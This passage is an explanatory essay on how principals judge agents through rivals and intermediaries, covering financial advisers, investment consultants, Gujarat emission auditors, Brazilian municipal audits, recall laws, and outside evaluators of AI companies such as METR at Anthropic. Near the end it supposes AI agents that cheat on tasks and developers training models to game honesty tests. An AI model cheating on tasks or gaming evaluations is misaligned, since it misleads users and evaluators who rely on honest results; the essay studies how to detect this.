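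Relying on a single agent does not safely avoid this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger lone advisers and became less accurate as a result. Choosing more varied judges may work better. When Carro and colleagues put three copies of one model on a panel, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often (25.8%) than they corrected wrong ones (17.7%). With different models on the panel, outnumbered judges corrected wrong answers more often (25.8%) than they gave up right ones (18.7%).

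Switching costs protect agents even when everyone can see their faults. If changing advisers would cost a client $500 in fees and time, she has no reason to leave over a fault that will cost her $400, however clearly a rival demonstrates it. An adviser who knows this can take up to $500 more from her than a rival would without losing her. AI users face a similar problem when switching systems would mean redoing work they built around the first one. They can still ask a second system to check the first one's work, but the first company is unlikely to lose their business over any faults the check reveals.

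### What the principal still has to be able to judge

Comparing agents' results is the least demanding method for the principal. She needs results that arrive in time, from agents who faced the same conditions and didn't all behave alike. Voters in neighbouring states can sometimes get such results, but a saver with two retirement advisers usually gets them too late.

A rival can expose an agent's fault much sooner than the principal would alone, but this helps only if she can then check the fault. Many faults are hard to find but easy to check once someone points them out. For example, a second adviser might show a saver an excessive charge in her current adviser's fee schedule, which she can check herself. She can then leave if another adviser charges less and switching isn't too expensive. If the second adviser instead says that her plan is badly diversified, she may be unable to tell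 whether this is true, and she still won't know which adviser to keep.

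## Whether trusted intermediaries can judge on the principal's behalf

A saver who can't tell which of two rival advisers is right could ask someone who isn't competing for the job. Pension funds hire consultants to judge their investment managers, regulators rely on auditors, and voters rely on journalists. If the intermediary judges well and reports honestly, the principal can use the right to replace an agent without understanding the agent's work.

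### When advice is worth following

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that people who know little about politics can still choose well by taking advice from the right people. In their model, a voter chooses between two options, and a speaker says which is better. The speaker may lie, and the voter is unsure what the speaker knows or wants. Lupia (2004) explains in slides on the model that the speaker will normally persuade the voter only if the speaker seems knowledgeable and seems to share the voter's interests.

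A speaker who doesn't share the listener's interests can still be credible if the speaker expects someone to check the claim, faces a penalty for lying, or has to make a visible and substantial effort to be heard. Jurors often believe witnesses they have never met, partly because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and the state can prosecute them for perjury.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and an adviser knows which. There is a 60% chance that the adviser shares the principal's interests and tells the truth. Otherwise, he wants the agent to stay and praises her even if she is bad. His criticism is therefore always right, while his praise is right about 71% of the time. A principal who follows his advice makes the right decision 80% of the time, which is often enough to make the agent in the earlier incentive model behave well.

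Suppose the principal knows that her adviser is biased and gains 4 whenever he saves a bad agent's job. If checks expose one lie in five, a penalty of just over 20 for each exposed lie is enough to keep him honest, so the principal can rely on his advice despite his bias.

Visible effort is informative because people rarely spend a lot of money on things that don't matter to them. In 1988 Californians voted on five rival insurance measures, and insurers campaigned heavily. Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the industry supported, voted much like people who knew the details. They could use the industry's position as a guide even though the industry was not on their side.

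The model's conditions depend on what the voter believes about the speaker, and those beliefs may be wrong. A dishonest adviser who seems expert and friendly will also persuade people. Most of the clients in ASIC's study trusted advisers whose advice was rarely good.

### Who judges the judge

A principal who can't judge an agent may be just as unable to judge the intermediary. She could ask someone else to check the intermediary, but she would then have to know whether that person was competent and honest, and so on. Penalties for lying don't remove this regress, because somebody has to recognise a false report before anyone can punish it.

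In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) addresses the closely related problem of how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, but she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He also warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

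Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a novice starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's support makes the claim 80% likely, and support from a second, independent expert raises this to 94%. But if the second expert tends to repeat what the first one says, and is equally likely to do so whether the first is right or wrong, the second opinion adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence to his opinion, however many of them there are.

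In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail, for example, if the followers chose their guru carefully, because their choice would then be evidence that he was reliable. But the novice would need to know how they chose him.

A degree shows that other experts approve of someone, so relying on credentials mostly leaves a novice to judge those experts instead. Bias is easier for a novice to investigate, and there is good reason to ask who funded a study. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund research on their most promising drugs, so bias might not explain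 the whole gap.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence, and it offers a way out of the regress because the novice can check some of it herself. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. An expert who keeps getting such questions right, when there were many possible answers, is probably not guessing. The novice can then extend some trust to people this expert trains or recommends.

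Judging experts by their track records works only if the results become visible in time and the novice can find them. A juror, for example, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right before. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better justified judgments when experts disagree.

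### Investment consultants

An intermediary's record can be much easier to evaluate than an agent's, because one intermediary may judge many agents. In the earlier example, an investment manager who beat the market by an average of 2% a year needed 36 years to show that this was more than luck. A consultant who recommended 36 such managers could show the same about the recommendations in a single year if the managers' luck was independent. In practice, some of their luck is shared, so the consultant would need longer, but a client should still be able to judge a consultant much sooner than a manager.

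Pension funds could therefore have used consultants to solve the problem that made their own dismissals of managers so unprofitable. Because consultants don't publish their past recommendations, *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used surveys that asked them which managers of American shares they recommended between 1999 and 2011. The consultants who answered in 2011 had about 90% of the world consulting market.

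Consultants' advice had a large effect on where clients put their money. When a third of consultants began to recommend a fund, it grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. But Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that recommended funds did better than others. On a simple average, recommended funds earned about 1% less, apparently because they were larger and large funds tended to do worse.

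*Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared what investment consultants told clients with what their recommendations had earned, using ten years of records that Britain's financial regulator had obtained from three leading firms. On average, the firms claimed that the products they recommended beat market benchmarks by 1.73% a year. Those products earned 0.20% a year less than similar ones.

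The firms could reach their figures using real returns. They compared their recommended products with market benchmarks, which the average professional fund also beat before fees. Some firms counted only products that had stayed on their recommended list for a minimum time, which excluded many failures. One firm claimed that 88% of its recommended products beat their benchmarks over five years. Cookson and colleagues found that, across the three firms, only about 52% beat the median product of the same kind.

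A client who suspected all three firms of exaggerating still couldn't find the best one by choosing the highest claim, because the ranking of the claims didn't match the ranking of the results.

Clients pay these consultants and can dismiss them, but a client who can't evaluate a consultant is no better able to use that right than the right to dismiss a manager. Some clients may not mind. Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that clients may want reassurance, or someone to blame if a manager does badly. A pension fund's trustees are themselves agents, and a consultant can protect them from blame even if the pensioners gain nothing.

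Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that clients or regulators could require consultants to disclose their records as fully as fund managers do. Clients could then make the comparison that the researchers needed special data to make.

### Auditors and the firms that pay them

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Normally, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their licence. But plants typically paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

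*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for the new system (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research). Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers had randomly assigned. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

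Under the normal system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the new system together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

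Under the normal system, the right to replace an auditor worked very well for the plants. A plant's managers could see immediately whether a report was favourable and hire someone else if it wasn't. Auditors therefore had a strong incentive to please the plants, while the regulator, which needed accurate reports, had no part in choosing them. The experiment improved the reports partly by taking away the plants' right to replace their auditors.

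The regress was also fairly easy to stop here. A second reading from the same place is cheap, and anyone can see that two readings are far apart without understanding chemistry. The regulator still had to trust the agencies that took the second reading, but those agencies didn't depend on the plants for business as the auditors had.

### Telling voters what auditors found

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for about ten days, then published a summary of their findings. The federal government paid the auditors well and the mayors didn't choose them, so the auditors had little reason to skew their findings in anyone's favor.

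*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 towns whose mayors could run for a second term in 2004. A lottery had selected some for audit before the election and others after it, so only voters in the first group could have known the results when they voted. Across all the towns, an audit before the election made no significant difference to whether the mayor won. But when the audit found two violations linked to corruption, publishing the results before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. With three violations, the reduction was almost 14 points.

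Voters apparently expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than they expected. The audit reports had a larger effect in towns with local radio. In towns with one station, two violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points. In towns with local radio where auditors found no corruption, early publication of the report raised the mayor's chance by 17 points.

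Later experiments were much less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six trials from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations. In the two months before an election, researchers gave randomly selected voters accurate information about their politicians' performance through flyers, text messages or videos. Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4, but neither effect was statistically significant. The results are hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than 2.8 points after bad news.

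Voters in these trials had plenty to learn, since the correlation between their earlier opinions of politicians' performance and the actual record was only 0.05. But the information didn't noticeably change how honest or hard-working they thought their politicians were. Voters who considered the source credible did not respond more than others, which doesn't fit well with Lupia and McCubbins's theory. In some of the trials, voters may not have understood the information.

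The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a small change in votes can decide a close election. Suppose mayors' results range evenly from losing by 20 percentage points to winning by 20. If 1.4% of voters switch from the mayor to her main rival, her margin falls by 2.8 points, and about 7% of mayors lose an election they would otherwise have won. That matches the effect of two violations in Brazil. The later trials could reliably detect only a change in about 5% of votes, so they could easily have missed a switch this small.

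Voters in Brazil also received the news more publicly. Opposition candidates used the audit reports in their campaigns, and one showed them on a large screen in the centre of town. The later trials mostly informed people privately. Three also tested public presentations, which increased support for politicians after good news but had no clear effect after bad news. Most of that increase came from one trial, so it is weak evidence that publicity was the missing factor.

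### Recall with and without a finding of fault

An intermediary can also decide whether voters may use their right at all. Under Britain's Recall of MPs Act 2015, voters can sign a recall petition only after a court or the House of Commons has found that their Member of Parliament (MP) did something wrong. In California, by contrast, people who want to recall a politician must state a reason, but nobody can rule that the reason isn't good enough.

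| | Governor of California | British MP |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of fault | None needed | A prison sentence, a conviction for false expenses claims, or a suspension from the Commons of at least 10 sitting days |
| Signatures | 12% of the votes cast at the last election for governor | 10% of registered voters in the constituency |
| Time to collect them | 160 days | Six weeks |
| If enough people sign | A vote on whether to remove the governor | The MP loses the seat but can stand in the election to fill it |

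California voters can remove politicians for decisions they dislike. In 2018 they recalled Josh Newman, a state senator, after he supported a higher fuel tax. No court or committee had to find that he had done anything wrong, so voters could remove him based only on their opinion of his record, whether or not that opinion was sound. Newman won the seat back two years later.

In Britain, courts and parliamentary investigators find out what happened, and voters only need to decide how much it matters. Four of the first five recall petitions, held between 2018 and 2023, reached the threshold. The other, in North Antrim, fell just short at 9.4%, and the MP kept his seat.

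The British system protects MPs against removal for things they didn't do, but it protects voters less well, because they can't start a petition against an MP who is merely lazy or incompetent. This restriction may do voters little harm if they are poor judges of competence. But if they can recognise a serious failure that breaks no rule, they must wait until the next general election to remove the MP.

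It also gives MPs some power to protect their colleagues. In 2021 the Commons standards committee found that Owen Paterson, an MP in the governing party, had broken lobbying rules, and recommended a suspension long enough to trigger a recall petition. MPs from his party voted to pause the case and review the procedure. The government gave way the next day after a public outcry, and Paterson resigned. His constituents could see what his party was trying to do without being experts on lobbying.

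### Outside evaluators of AI companies

AI users face a similar problem because they can't see how a company trains its models or what its internal tests have found. Some companies now let outside evaluators look. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work there was equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

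Anthropic did not pay METR, although it gave METR free use of its models. But it controlled METR's access and could remove any non-public information from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

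Outsiders still learned something from METR's access that they wouldn't otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had announced that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic put the speedup at just below two in a private version of the same document and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

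Some critics doubt that METR can do the job. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies.

In May 2026, METR nevertheless stated publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence (METR, 2026). An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have been less critical. Lupia and McCubbins's theory gives some reason to trust a speaker who risks something to deliver a message. But outsiders can't tell whether METR has ever softened a criticism to protect its access.

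Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can't make Anthropic change anything. Its findings matter only if the company, its customers or a government acts on them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this kind of arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing commercial secrets or information that criminals could use. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator has to rely on judgment, and Cotra wants the evidence to be public. An inspector in Gujarat could test an auditor's report by taking another reading, but nobody can yet check a judgment about the risk of losing control of AI in the same way.

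Some behaviour is much easier to test. Suppose an outside tester gives several AI agents the same tasks and counts how often each one cheats. If one agent cheats in 1% of runs and another in 50%, a user with 100 such tasks can expect about one case of cheating from the first and 50 from the second. She might never notice the cheating herself, but she can read the test results and switch to the more honest agent.

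Such a tester would need less help from developers than METR does, because it could test models already on sale. Users would still have to ask who paid it, especially if AI developers were among its customers. The tasks might not resemble a particular user's work, and developers who cared about their ranking could train their models to do well on similar tests without making them more honest elsewhere. The tester could make this harder by keeping some tasks secret and changing them often, but users would then have to take more of its work on trust.

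A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, for example by requiring every large AI developer to have an independent audit each year. But Gujarat required its plants to have an annual outside audit, and the requirement did not make the audits truthful. If AI developers could choose and pay their auditors, and drop those who wrote unwelcome reports, the auditors would have much the same reason to please them. A government could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as Duflo and colleagues did, but it would also need a second team able to check their work.
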